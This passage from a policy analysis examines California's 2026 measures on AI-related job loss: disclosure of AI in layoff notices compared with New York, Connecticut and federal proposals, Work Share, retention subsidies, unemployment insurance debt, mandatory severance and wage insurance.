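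New York also requires 90 days' notice and covers some smaller employers. Employers with 50 or more full-time employees must give notice of certain layoffs of 25 people, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. New York has therefore tried a longer notice period, lower thresholds and a weaker test of causation than those in California's final law.

National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices in a little over a year and that none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. Giella reported in December 2026 that there were still none, but she may have relied on the same one-year count, since she wrote "in the year since".

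Employers nationwide attributed about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If 5% of the New York companies had done the same, about eight would have checked the box, but none did. This comparison is rough because it mixes a share of jobs with a share of companies, so it can't prove that anyone answered falsely. The absence of checked boxes also fits the evidence that AI has reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs.

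But some companies may well have avoided the question. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". SHRM's article quoted a similar complaint about the original proposal, which would also have required employers to provide access to training for workers displaced by AI. That requirement would have given employers another reason to answer no.

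The Silicon Valley Leadership Group cited New York as evidence that AI layoffs are hard to identify, writing that no notice had attributed layoffs "solely" to AI. New York's form doesn't use that word, so New York's result suggests that California's move from "in whole" to "substantial part" won't be enough to get employers to disclose.

California's law improves on New York's form by asking for the jobs affected and the work being automated. But it is weaker when an employer leaves out the AI heading, because EDD can't tell whether the employer considered the question, whereas leaving the box empty on New York's form is in effect answering no. A New York senate bill from January 2026, *An Act to amend the labor law*, would add AI disclosure to the state's layoff-notice statute.

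### What to reveal about the technology

Early drafts of SB 951 would have required employers to name the AI system and its maker and to justify using it. The Chamber argued that this would expose trade secrets, vendor relationships and business strategy. Legislators dropped the justification in June and the maker's name in August.

Removing the maker's name was a reasonable compromise. The name could have helped researchers see whether layoffs followed the use of particular products, but it would have been much less useful to a workforce board trying to place 60 former support staff. The board mainly needs to know what work they did and what work employers still need people to do.

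The Chamber's remaining objection, that the law never defines a "category or type" of AI, has more merit. Its example was software that drafts documents and does administrative work, which one employer might call generative AI and another productivity software. EDD couldn't then add their answers together. An employer might also fear a penalty for answering too broadly, or might breach a confidentiality agreement by naming the product.

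EDD could solve most of this by publishing a short list of categories, such as generative AI, other software and robots, with an example of each. New York's form already offers employers a choice of technologies. A space for a plain description would cover systems that don't fit the list.

### Whether to cover hiring that stops

The case for a hiring notice is strong because AI's clearest effect so far has been to reduce the hiring of young people. A law that covers only layoffs will miss most of this effect. The August 13 draft would have required employers with at least 75 people to report the positions they had decided not to fill, the work those positions involved and any new jobs created in their place.

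A decision to stop hiring is harder to report than a layoff because it may not have a date or a list of names. A manager might leave a job open for six months, then decide not to fill it. The draft covered only a "permanent" end to hiring but also asked employers whether the action was permanent or temporary, which would have confused them. The Assembly labor committee's staff recommended a minimum number of positions, but no later draft included one.

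The Labor Commissioner's office expected enforcing SB 951 to cost it about $1.5 million in the first year and $1.4 million a year after that. It expected the hiring notice to create more work than the layoff disclosures. The office planned to hire AI experts for the investigations, which would probably have been long because investigators would have had to find employers that had quietly stopped recruiting and then establish why. The University of California expected significant costs to track its own decisions as an employer.

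The draft also might not have covered ordinary attrition. Once the customer-service company in the earlier example had shrunk from 200 agents to 160, it would start replacing agents who left again. It could then argue that it owed no notice because it had never permanently stopped hiring agents. The February draft would have fit this case better because it also covered reductions in hiring.

New York legislators' AI Labor Information Act would instead require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on AI's effects on their workforce. The reports would include jobs lost, hours cut, jobs created and positions left unfilled because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The labor department would publish the results by industry, region and business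 size.

A regular report works better than a notice for tracking hiring because an employer can count unfilled positions without having to decide which day hiring ended. Asking about jobs created also gives a fairer picture. But an annual report is too slow for early warning, and employers would still judge the cause themselves. Asking a sample of employers a few questions every quarter would cost less and produce results sooner.

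Both houses passed the New York bill in June 2026, according to the Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported on September 4 that lawmakers were still urging Hochul to act. Giella's December survey of state laws doesn't mention the bill.

### Who checks the answers

The February draft had its own enforcement system, which included back pay, daily penalties and lawsuits. It would also have let anyone report a suspected violation to the Labor Commissioner, with supporting documents such as executives' public statements, securities filings or shareholder reports. Legislators removed this system in June and relied on Cal-WARN's existing enforcement.

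The reporting provision was worth keeping. Executives have reason to tell investors that AI is saving money but to leave it out of a legal notice that may upset workers. If a company told shareholders in April that software would replace its billing staff, then sent a June layoff notice that didn't mention technology, the Labor Commissioner would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. The commissioner can already read public filings and, during an investigation, examine an employer's books and records.

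### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, adds a technology question to layoff notices and regulates AI in hiring and other employment decisions. According to Giella, employers must evaluate whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. "Connected to" appears to be a lower threshold than California's "substantial part". The law has been in force for only about two months, so it is too early to tell whether employers will answer differently from those in New York.

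Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Representative Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, said the data would also cover hiring and retraining.

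A national rule would let California compare its figures with other states'. But the bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) described a separate push for better data by a bipartisan pair of senators in July.

### Making the notices more reliable

The most useful change would be to require every Cal-WARN notice to answer a question about technology, even if the answer is no. The question should be about facts an employer can check, such as "Will software or machines do any of the work these employees do now, and which parts?" This is easier to answer and verify than "Did AI cause this layoff?", which could lead to an argument about motives. An employer could separately explain how much the technology contributed to its decision.

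EDD would also need to define "substantial part". One workable test is whether the employer would have cut the same positions at about the same time without the technology. A company that lost a customer and closed the whole team serving it could answer yes, even if it had also bought new software. If the company kept the customer and gave the work to an AI system, it would answer no, and the layoff would count. Examples like these would help a personnel office more than an abstract definition would.

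The state could then check a sample of notices each year, including some that don't mention AI. Investigators could ask for the business plan behind the layoff, the software contract and a description of who or what took over the work. Even a small random sample would help the state estimate how often employers fail to mention AI's role in a layoff, whereas investigating only complaints would mostly catch well-known companies.

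EDD already has records it could use for these checks. It could compare each notice with the unemployment claims that followed, as Hyman and colleagues did for six large layoffs, to see whether the numbers and occupations matched. It could also use employers' quarterly wage reports to find companies whose staff had fallen sharply without a notice, through several small layoffs or attrition, and ask them what had happened.

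Wage reports arrive too late to provide the first warning and don't identify occupations or causes, so they would work best as a check on the notices. If employers reported few AI layoffs while payrolls shrank in industries highly exposed to AI, the state would know to question the low count.

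## Keeping workers employed with shorter hours and subsidies

Under California's Work Share program, an employer that needs less labor can cut the hours of a whole group of workers instead of laying people off, and the state pays the workers part of an unemployment benefit for the lost time. In the order, Newsom called such programs "underutilized" and asked LWDA for a plan to raise enrollment.

There is fairly good evidence that programs like Work Share save jobs in a temporary slump. They are less suited to job losses from AI, because a company that automates work usually doesn't expect to need the same people again. Several news reports said the order also sought subsidies for companies that keep workers rather than automate, but its text contains no such proposal.

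### How Work Share works

The California Employment Development Department's *Guide for Work Sharing Employers* (April 2026 edition) lists the rules for work sharing. An employer must include at least two employees, and they must make up at least 10% of its workforce or of a unit such as a department. Each participant's hours and wages must fall by 10% to 60%. The employer can't cut participants' health or retirement benefits unless it makes the same cut for everyone else. Temporary, seasonal and leased workers can't take part, and any union that represents the participants must sign the application.

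A plan lasts 12 months, and the employer can renew it. Participants go through one unpaid waiting week, like other people on unemployment insurance. They must accept any work their employer offers, but they don't have to look for another job.

Work Share pays a benefit proportional to the cut in hours. For example, a worker might earn $1,200 a week and qualify for the state maximum of $450 if laid off. If the employer cuts that worker's hours by 20%, wages fall to $960 and Work Share pays 20% of $450, or $90. The worker then receives $1,050, a loss of $150 a week instead of $240.

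Because of the $450 maximum, the program replaces much less of a high earner's lost pay:

| Normal weekly pay | Pay after a 20% cut | Full benefit if laid off | Work Share benefit | Share of lost pay replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $400 | $250 | $50 | 50% |
| $1,200 | $960 | $450 | $90 | 38% |
| $3,000 | $2,400 | $450 | $90 | 15% |

A programmer earning $3,000 a week would hardly notice the $90, but might still prefer a four-day week to a one-in-five chance of losing the job.

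Workers whose hours fall can also claim ordinary partial unemployment benefits without a plan from their employer, but these are less generous. California ignores a quarter of a claimant's earnings and subtracts the rest from the full benefit. For the worker now earning $960, the state would subtract $720 from the $450 benefit and pay nothing.

### Who pays for it

If a company pays five workers $1,200 a week each but only has enough work for four, it saves $1,200 a week whether it lays off one person or cuts everyone's hours by 20%. Benefits also total $450 a week either way, paid to one laid-off worker or as $90 to each of the five.

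Work Share is cheap in a short slump but can cost more than a layoff in a long one. A laid-off worker can collect benefits for at most 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total, and stops collecting on finding a job. Work Share can continue for a year, which would cost $22,950 for the five workers after the waiting week (51 × $450).

Employers bear some of this cost. EDD's *Work Sharing Information for Employers FAQs* explain that the program is included in the unemployment insurance tax, but EDD's guide warns that the benefits count against an employer's reserve account, as layoff benefits do, and can raise its tax rate in later years. Employers that reimburse the state for benefits instead of paying the tax get a bill for the full amount. The company in the example would also keep paying for five people's health coverage instead of four.

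### Why so few employers use it

Of the 1,993,823 people who claimed unemployment benefits nationwide in the week ending November 29, 2025, 22,709 claimed them through Work Share or an equivalent program in another state, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. That is about 1.1%, and the share was almost the same in March 2026.

California started the first such program in 1978, expecting large public-sector layoffs after voters capped property taxes. The layoffs never came, but private companies used the program. More than 6,000 employers now use its website, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Employers Can Now Manage Work Sharing Program Appeals Online* (2026). That count may include companies whose plans have ended, since they can keep their accounts. UCSF's *Keeping vulnerable Californians in jobs* (2025) reported low take-up in the state, especially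 among disadvantaged workers.

Many employers don't know the program exists. Those that use it have to complete a certification for each participant for every week of reduced hours, so a company with 200 participants would complete about 10,000 in a year. The state has reduced the paperwork burden somewhat. It moved applications online during the pandemic and made the change permanent in 2022, as CalChamber's *Work Sharing Program* explains.

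Low use isn't inevitable, since Rodriguez, Segal and von Wachter found in *Short-Time Compensation in the U.S. and California from 2000 to 2022* that these programs covered more than 40% of unemployment claimants in some states during certain months of the Great Recession or the pandemic. But the federal government reimbursed states for the benefits during the pandemic, so California might find it harder to reach such levels with its own money.

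### Does it save jobs?

Rodriguez and colleagues also followed Californians through three downturns. People on Work Share had only small, temporary drops in earnings and usually stayed with their employer. Those who were laid off did much worse at first. However, among people who filed claims in the Great Recession, overall earnings had fallen by similar, moderate amounts in both groups two years later.

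This comparison can't show that Work Share caused the better outcomes, because employers are more likely to use the program for workers they want to keep, and those workers would probably have done better anyway. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Evaluating the Labor Market Effects of Short-Time Compensation in California* describes a project meant to produce the first causal estimates.

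The best causal evidence is from Europe, where governments use these programs, known there as short-time work, on a much larger scale. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's program during the Great Recession in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023). Eligibility depended on a company's industry and on whether it had more than 15 employees, so they could compare similar companies that did and didn't qualify. Short-time work reduced hours per employee by about 40% and raised the number of employees by about 45%, compared with what would have happened without it. But the employment gains disappeared when the subsidy ended, because the slump outlasted it. The program also held back hiring at more productive companies by keeping workers at less productive ones.

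Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler (2021) compared Swiss workplaces that applied for subsidized shorter hours and were approved by regional officials with those that were turned down. Approval led to fewer dismissals in the following years, so the program prevented layoffs instead of just postponing them. The savings on unemployment benefits may have covered much of the program's cost.

Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found more mixed results in France, using regional differences in how the program operated in 2009. The program saved jobs at a low cost per job at companies whose revenue had collapsed, particularly those with heavy debts. At companies with milder losses, it reduced hours without saving jobs.

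Together, the studies suggest that short-time work is good value when a company is in serious but temporary trouble. A company that has just installed a successful AI system may not be in trouble.

There is also a theoretical case for subsidizing shorter hours. Employers may lay off too many people because the public pays part of the unemployment benefits. *Optimal Short-Time Work Policy in Recessions*, a 2026 paper from the Cleveland Fed, models short-time work as a way to reduce this problem while unemployment insurance protects workers' incomes. The argument is weaker when a job has permanently lost its value, since the worker would usually be better off moving to another.

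### When the work isn't coming back

It isn't entirely clear whether a company that automates can use Work Share. On its web page for employers, the California Employment Development Department (EDD) describes the program as a temporary alternative to layoffs for businesses whose production or services have declined, and prohibits using it as "a transition to a layoff". But EDD also says in its guide that employers that have to shrink permanently can use the program to avoid layoffs, and it asks on the application whether the plan replaces a permanent layoff.

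The company can reconcile the two by shrinking without dismissing anyone. The customer-service company in the earlier example had 200 agents and, after installing an AI system, needed only 160. It could cut everyone's hours by 20%, then restore them gradually as agents quit or retired. If 40 left over the year, the remaining 160 would be back to full time by year's end.

For agents earning $1,200 a week, Work Share benefits would cost about $468,000, because the company would average 20 surplus agents over the year (20 × $450 × 52). If the company laid off 40 agents instead, they could collect at most the same total over 26 weeks each. Layoffs would cost the unemployment fund less if some of the 40 found work quickly, but Work Share would spare all of them a job search.

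The plan would need adjusting in the seventh month, when the average cut would fall below the 10% minimum. The company could then rotate larger cuts among smaller groups of agents, which EDD allows.

The main drawback is that nobody new gets hired that year. Work Share would protect the existing agents but do nothing for the young people who would have replaced those leaving, and AI seems to have hurt young people most so far.

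Shorter hours can also give a company time to find out whether the technology works. If the AI system handles routine questions well but upsets customers who have complicated problems, the company can return its agents to full-time work instead of recruiting and training replacements, as it would have to if it had laid them off.

Using the freed time for retraining is the strongest reply to the charge that Work Share only delays inevitable layoffs. A 20% cut in hours frees about 400 hours a year for a full-time worker. Participants can take approved courses while they collect benefits, but California doesn't require them to. A stricter version for companies that automate could limit support to one year and require a plan to train each worker for a specific job.

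Germany has had a similar program since April 2024. Its Qualifizierungsgeld, or "qualification allowance", replaces 60% of the net pay that workers lose while they retrain to stay at the same company, or 67% if they have children. The employer pays for the training, which must last more than 120 hours. At least 20% of the company's workforce must need retraining because of structural change, or 10% if it has fewer than 250 employees. The allowance would suit workers affected by AI better than ordinary Work Share because it doesn't depend on their old work returning.

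### Temporary subsidized jobs

Under Directive 3a, LWDA is to review "temporary subsidized employment programs like CalWORKs/JobsNOW". CalWORKs provides cash aid and help finding work to poor families with children. San Francisco's JobsNOW, which began in 2009 with federal stimulus money, pays part of the wages when employers hire people who are struggling to find work.

Hiring subsidies help people get a new job, whereas Work Share helps them keep the one they have. A subsidy can persuade an employer to hire someone with a gap in their work history, who then gains recent experience and a reference. But when the subsidy ends, the employer may let the person go or take on another subsidized worker instead.

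Danielle Cummings and Dan Bloom (2020) reviewed randomized trials of 13 American subsidized job programs, including some in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Employment generally rose while the jobs lasted, but the effects afterward were mixed. The participants were mostly people with serious barriers to work, such as a criminal record or long dependence on welfare, so the results may not apply to someone like a laid-off marketing manager.

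To use this approach for people displaced by AI, California would first have to change the eligibility rules. Many of these people wouldn't qualify for CalWORKs because they have savings, a working spouse or no children. The state could instead offer a wage subsidy to employers that hire anyone who has been out of work for six months, with a larger payment if the person is still employed there a year later. Young people who have never had a job would need a separate rule, since a program that requires a previous layoff would exclude them.

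### Did Newsom propose paying companies not to automate?

The New York Times' *California's Governor Signs A.I. Order Aimed at Protecting Workers* (2026) reported that Newsom had told agencies to study how to subsidize companies that keep employees rather than replace them with AI. SiliconANGLE repeated this the same day. The Decoder's *California governor signs first US executive order to protect workers* listed the subsidies among the order's "specifics", without saying that agencies had only been told to study them.

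Neither the order's 14 directives nor the governor's press release mentions such a subsidy. CalMatters described the order more accurately as calling for a study of "subsidized employment". The Times may have been referring to that, to Work Share or to something officials said in a briefing. Agencies could still recommend a retention subsidy, since directive 3a is broad.

In his Washington speech that week, Newsom criticized "a payroll tax system that taxes jobs and then subsidizes automation", the Times reported. His office said agencies could consider tax changes, although the order doesn't mention them. Lower payroll taxes would make every worker cheaper to employ, including those whose jobs are safe. California could do little on its own, because the largest payroll taxes, for Social Security and Medicare, are federal.

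### What a retention subsidy would cost

The Paycheck Protection Program shows how expensive it can be to pay companies to keep workers. During the pandemic, the federal government lent about $800 billion to businesses, most of them with fewer than 500 employees. It forgave the loans if the businesses kept employment and wages close to their earlier levels for two to six months.

Only 23% to 34% of Paycheck Protection Program money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, according to a 2022 study by David Autor and colleagues that Rodriguez and colleagues cite. The study estimated that keeping one job for a year cost $169,000 to $258,000, roughly three to four times the annual earnings of someone making $1,200 a week.

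The program was designed for speed in an emergency, and a smaller one could choose its recipients more carefully. But a subsidy to prevent automation would also have to roughly match what the company would save by automating. Suppose an agent costs $62,400 a year in wages and an AI system can do the same work for $12,400. The company would save $50,000 a year by replacing the agent, so a $10,000 subsidy wouldn't change its decision. As AI gets cheaper, the subsidy would have to grow.

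In a slump, by contrast, the company expects to need the agent again and wants to avoid the cost of hiring. A modest payment for a few months may be enough to keep the agent employed.

The state would also have to work out which jobs were at risk. If it could identify the 40 surplus agents at the customer-service company, keeping them would cost $2 million a year. If it couldn't, it might have to pay for all 200, which would cost $10 million, or $250,000 for each job saved. The company would have an incentive to claim that it was about to automate all 200 jobs, and officials would struggle to prove otherwise.

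Work Share is harder to exploit than a retention subsidy because workers receive benefits only if the company cuts their hours, which means giving up some of their labor. A company that never intended to automate could collect a retention subsidy without changing its plans.

A narrower subsidy could avoid some of the waste. The state could pay only when a company moves someone from automated work into a different job, and only after EDD's wage records show that the person has stayed for a year at similar pay. Some companies would still be paid for transfers they had already planned, but the state would be supporting jobs with a future, and the payments would not continue indefinitely.

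### Helping small businesses adopt AI

Directive 11 tells GO-Biz to help businesses, especially small ones, adopt "opportunity AI" in ways that support competition and growth "while supporting workforce training and retention". This is the opposite of subsidizing employers not to automate. GO-Biz is also to work with LWDA and the Employment Training Panel, a state body that helps employers pay for training.

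The governor's press release promises small businesses "educational and incentive opportunities". The order itself refers only to "educational and other initiatives", so it allows financial incentives but doesn't require any. It also doesn't require businesses that get help to keep their staff.

Firms can adopt AI and keep their workers. If AI lets a bookkeeping firm with ten employees process invoices in half the time, the firm could take on more clients with the same staff. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, similarly told SiliconANGLE that AI should take over repetitive work so that people can do more creative and strategic work. But if the firm can't find more clients, it may need only seven people, and better advice on using AI could then lead it to lay off the other three.

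GO-Biz can influence this through what it teaches, and collaborative use of AI is a sensible place to start. In the payroll data, young workers appear to fare worse where people hand whole tasks to AI than where they work with it. A course could show bookkeepers how to use AI to find errors and explain a client's finances, instead of only showing the owner how to automate data entry.

If GO-Biz offers money as well as advice, it could require businesses that take the money to train the affected staff and not lay them off for a year. Many of these businesses would have kept their staff anyway, so GO-Biz shouldn't count every retained worker as a job saved, though the training would still have some value.

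The state would need to check the results itself, because Cal-WARN doesn't cover most small businesses. EDD's quarterly wage records could show how many people each business employed before it got help and a year later. If more businesses applied than GO-Biz could advise, GO-Biz could choose among them by lottery and compare the two groups. Research on AI and jobs mostly lacks fair comparisons like this between similar companies that did and didn't get help adopting AI.

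## Supporting people who lose their jobs: severance and income

A California office worker who loses a $95,000 job can collect at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits, about a quarter of their former pay, and the employer generally doesn't have to offer severance. Under directive 3a, LWDA had to review this safety net and, where practicable, compare it with other countries' policies.

A higher weekly benefit would be the most direct improvement, but the fund that pays it owes the federal government about $22 billion. Mandatory severance would cost the state little but could discourage hiring. Good American evidence supports wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, though California would recover less of the cost than the federal government did.

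### What the state pays now

A 52-year-old who earns $95,000 a year, or $1,827 a week, and loses the job after eight years would get $450 a week in unemployment insurance, about 25% of their pay. The insurance is meant to replace half of a worker's wages, but everyone who earned more than $900 a week gets the same $450. The payments last for up to 26 weeks and total at most $11,700 before federal income tax.

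The $450 maximum is still current. It appears in EDD's *Quick Statistics* for September 2025, when the average payment was $377, and in EDD's April 2026 guide to Work Share. Legislators set it in 2001 and have never linked it to inflation. If they had, it would have reached $765 by late 2024, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2024), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. That would replace 42% of the 52-year-old's pay. About half of California workers now earn too much to get half their wages back, up from about 30% when the current levels took effect.

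About 40% of unemployed Californians receive unemployment benefits in a given year, compared with 30% nationally. Some of the others are ineligible, but the Legislative Analyst's Office says some companies also appeal valid claims to keep their own tax rates down. In August 2026, CBS News' *California EDD faces surge in claims as residents struggle to get benefits* reported that some people were having trouble getting any help from the state's Employment Development Department (EDD).

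### Why California can't easily raise the benefit

California borrowed from the federal government to keep paying unemployment benefits during the pandemic and has not repaid the money. The debt was $21.7 billion at the end of 2025. EDD expects it to reach $22 billion at the end of 2026 and fall only to $21.4 billion a year later, according to CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026).

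Low tax revenue, along with the pandemic, has contributed to the unemployment fund's shortfall. Employers pay the state unemployment tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, the lowest base that federal law allows. At the average rate of 3.5%, that is about $250 per worker, whether the job pays $30,000 or $95,000. The tax raises roughly $5 billion a year, while benefits cost about $7 billion in a typical year. Rates are supposed to rise when the fund runs low, but employers have been on the highest rate schedule since 2004, according to the California Employment Development Department's forecast.

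Employers are repaying the loan through a federal surcharge that grows by $21 per worker every year. It began with the 2022 tax year, so it should reach $105 for 2026. Employers paid about $2.4 billion through 2025. CalTax, which represents taxpayers, wrote in May that they "have paid" $5.97 billion, but that total includes forecasts for 2026 and 2027. Taxpayers cover the interest, which the California Department of Finance put at $668 million for 2026–27.

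The debt will last for years. The U.S. Department of Labor projects that states will still owe $9.6 billion in September 2031, and California accounts for nearly all of what they owe today. In May, state senator Suzette Martinez Valladares, a Republican, proposed repaying at least $5 billion a year from the general fund, but the Senate shelved the proposal on a party-line vote.

In 2025, EDD was paying for about 18 million weeks of unemployment a year. At that volume, raising the average weekly payment by $100 would cost about $1.8 billion a year, more than a third of what employers pay in state contributions. The Legislative Analyst's Office called even minimal increases "unworkable" under the current system.

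It recommended taxing the first $46,800 of wages instead of $7,000, at a total rate of 1.9%. An employer would then pay $889 a year for the 52-year-old instead of about $250. Raising the wage base alone wouldn't be enough, because higher payments would push an employer's tax rate back down. The rate depends on how much the employer has paid in compared with what its former workers have drawn out. The analysts would therefore also redesign the rates and split the old debt between employers and the state.

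### How much a lost job costs

Even a generous unemployment benefit would cover only a small part of what many displaced workers lose. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvanians who had lost long-held jobs in the 1980s. More than five years later, they were still earning about 25% less than expected had they kept their jobs.

In a 2011 paper, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, who later worked on California's tracker, estimated 20-year earnings losses for men who had spent at least three years at a larger company before a mass layoff. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

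For someone on $95,000, 1.4 years of earnings is $133,000. The maximum unemployment benefit covers 9% of that.

These studies are an imperfect guide to job losses from AI. Many of the workers studied had spent years in manufacturing, and an accountant with widely used skills might recover faster. But if AI reduces demand for accountants everywhere, the next job may be hard to find or pay much less. Earnings losses also tend to continue after people find work, because their new jobs pay less, and unemployment insurance doesn't make up the difference.

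Losing a job can harm people's health as well as their income. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers rose sharply just after they lost their jobs and were still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later.

### Severance that employers choose to pay

Neither federal nor California law generally requires severance. Companies that offer it often pay one or two weeks' wages for each year of service, which would give the 52-year-old between $14,600 and $29,200. Large technology companies have sometimes paid much more. In its November 2022 layoffs, Meta offered American staff 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for every year of service. On those terms, the same worker would get 32 weeks' pay, or about $58,500.

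In return, the worker usually signs a release, giving up the right to sue over matters such as discrimination, wrongful dismissal or a disputed bonus. In a group layoff, federal law gives people aged 40 and over at least 45 days to consider a release and seven days to change their minds after signing. The employer must also disclose the job titles and ages of the people it did and didn't select, so the 52-year-old can check whether the cuts fell mostly on older staff. A release can't take away the right to unemployment benefits or to wages the employer undisputedly owes.

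In California, severance generally doesn't reduce unemployment benefits, because the state doesn't treat it as wages. Someone with four months' severance should still apply straight away, since the Employment Development Department doesn't normally backdate a claim just because the applicant waited. Pay in place of notice, however, can delay benefits.

Voluntary severance leaves large gaps. A struggling company may offer nothing, and people with the least bargaining power are the least likely to have severance in their contracts. Some employers also provide stock, but stock does little to help someone pay next month's rent unless they can sell it.

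### Severance that the law requires

New Jersey has required severance in mass layoffs since April 2023. An employer with at least 100 employees that lays off 50 or more in the state must generally pay each laid-off worker one week's wages for every full year of service. It owes each worker four more weeks' wages if it gives less than 90 days' notice. Workers can't waive this severance unless the state labor commissioner or a court approves.

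Other countries use quite different formulas. The table assumes that the 52-year-old earns the equivalent of $95,000 in each place and loses the job after eight years because the employer no longer needs the position.

| Place | Formula | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | $0 |
| New Jersey | One week's pay per year of service | 8 × $1,827 = $14,600 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 weeks' pay for each year worked from age 41, with weekly pay capped (£719 from April 2025) | 12 × £719 = £8,628, or $11,200 at $1.30 to the pound |
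| Spain | 20 days' pay per year of service, up to 12 months' pay | 160 × $260 = $41,600 |
| Austria | The employer pays 1.53% of wages into an account for the worker | 8 × $1,454 = $11,600, before fees and investment returns |

These are legal minimums, and unions or employers may agree on more. Britain caps the weekly pay used in its formula, so severance replaces a much larger share of a shop assistant's wages than of a well-paid programmer's. Spain's formula is far more generous to office workers, and it applies to dismissals for economic, technical, organizational or production reasons. A Spanish employer that replaces five bookkeepers with software must pay each of them under the same formula as one that replaces 500. New Jersey's law would not cover those five because its threshold is 50.

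Austria's system, introduced in 2003, works more like a savings plan. The employer contributes every month, so it owes no lump sum when it dismisses someone. Workers who quit can't withdraw the money immediately, but they keep the account and take it to their next job.

California could probably copy New Jersey's approach without conflicting with federal law. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act overrides many state laws on employee benefit plans. But in *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed Maine to require severance when large plants closed, because a one-time payment didn't require employers to run an ongoing plan. Federal law is therefore less likely to override a lump-sum requirement than a scheme that employers would have to administer.

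### Would mandatory severance backfire?

Severance makes layoffs more expensive, which can preserve jobs but can also make employers reluctant to cut staff when they need to. IZA World of Labor, a research service for policymakers, calls this reluctance the main concern with severance plans and suggests savings accounts as a possible alternative. In Austria, which uses such accounts, an employer has already paid its contributions, so it doesn't save any of that money by keeping or dismissing a particular person.

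Employers may also hire fewer people if they expect to owe them severance. David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab (2006) studied American court rulings that made it riskier to fire workers. One type of ruling reduced employment, and the initial effect was strongest among women, young people and those with less education. Severance is more predictable than lawsuits, so the results may not fully apply to it. Still, a law meant to protect workers from AI could make it even harder for young people to find their first job.

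New Jersey's formula limits this risk in one way, because employers owe no severance to workers in their first year. But the formula also makes the newest staff the cheapest to lay off.

Another worry is that employers would rush to automate before the rule took effect. The 60 customer-support representatives in the earlier layoff example earn $1,200 a week. If they had worked there for eight years on average, the company would owe them $576,000 under New Jersey's formula (60 × 8 × $1,200). If using AI saved the company $50,000 a year per position, as in the earlier subsidy example, it would save $3 million a year. The severance would equal only about ten weeks of those savings.

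A cost this size wouldn't stop the company from automating, but it could lead the company to bring forward layoffs it had planned for soon after the start date. Legislators could reduce this incentive by phasing in the formula over several years. The Austrian approach mostly avoids the problem because the cost builds up gradually.

### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance compensates workers whose next job pays less, a loss that unemployment benefits and most severance formulas don't cover. The federal government offered it to workers aged 50 and over under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Congress let the program's authority lapse in 2022.

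The payment was half the difference between the old wage and the new one, for up to two years. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 received $5,000 a year. The total couldn't exceed $10,000, and people whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

Those limits would exclude many office workers. If the 52-year-old moved from a $95,000 job to one paying $70,000, the federal program would have paid nothing despite the $25,000 pay cut. The same formula without the limits would pay the worker $12,500 a year, or $25,000 over two years. If the new job paid $50,000, the worker would qualify but reach the $10,000 limit in less than six months.

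*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) estimates the program's effects from census records on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 companies. It compares people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could distort the comparison, so the paper corrects for this using the same age groups among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected.

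Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar ineligible workers to have a job during the first two years, but the difference faded to zero after four years. By then, not counting the subsidies, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more than the ineligible workers, who had earned $68,630. They earned more mainly because they went back to work sooner, spending about 16 fewer weeks out of work over the four years.

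Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign of lower wages in people's new jobs, even though having the government cover half the pay cut could encourage people to take worse jobs. This may be because employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer. But the program didn't lead more people to switch industries, which some supporters had hoped it would do.

The program saved the government more in unemployment benefits and brought in more tax, which together exceeded what it spent on the subsidies. That may not hold for a much larger program, because people who return to work faster may take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled. The results also cover only workers around age 50, so they don't show how a 28-year-old programmer would respond.

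Trials abroad were less encouraging, but their rules made them harder to use. Canada required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that. Germany made people apply before starting the new job, and few did.

California would also recover less of the cost than the federal government would. Suppose wage insurance got the 52-year-old into the $70,000 job 13 weeks sooner, while the worker was still receiving unemployment benefits. The state fund would save $5,850, and the state would collect perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 in income tax on the extra wages. The unlimited formula would cost $25,000. Most of the additional tax would go to the federal government, so a state program for well-paid workers would probably need a limit, federal money or both.

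### Should it cover only people displaced by AI?

The AI Frontiers commentary *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues for insurance that specifically covers job losses caused by AI. A narrow program would cost less and might be easier to defend politically, since its recipients would have lost their jobs to a technology that benefits others.

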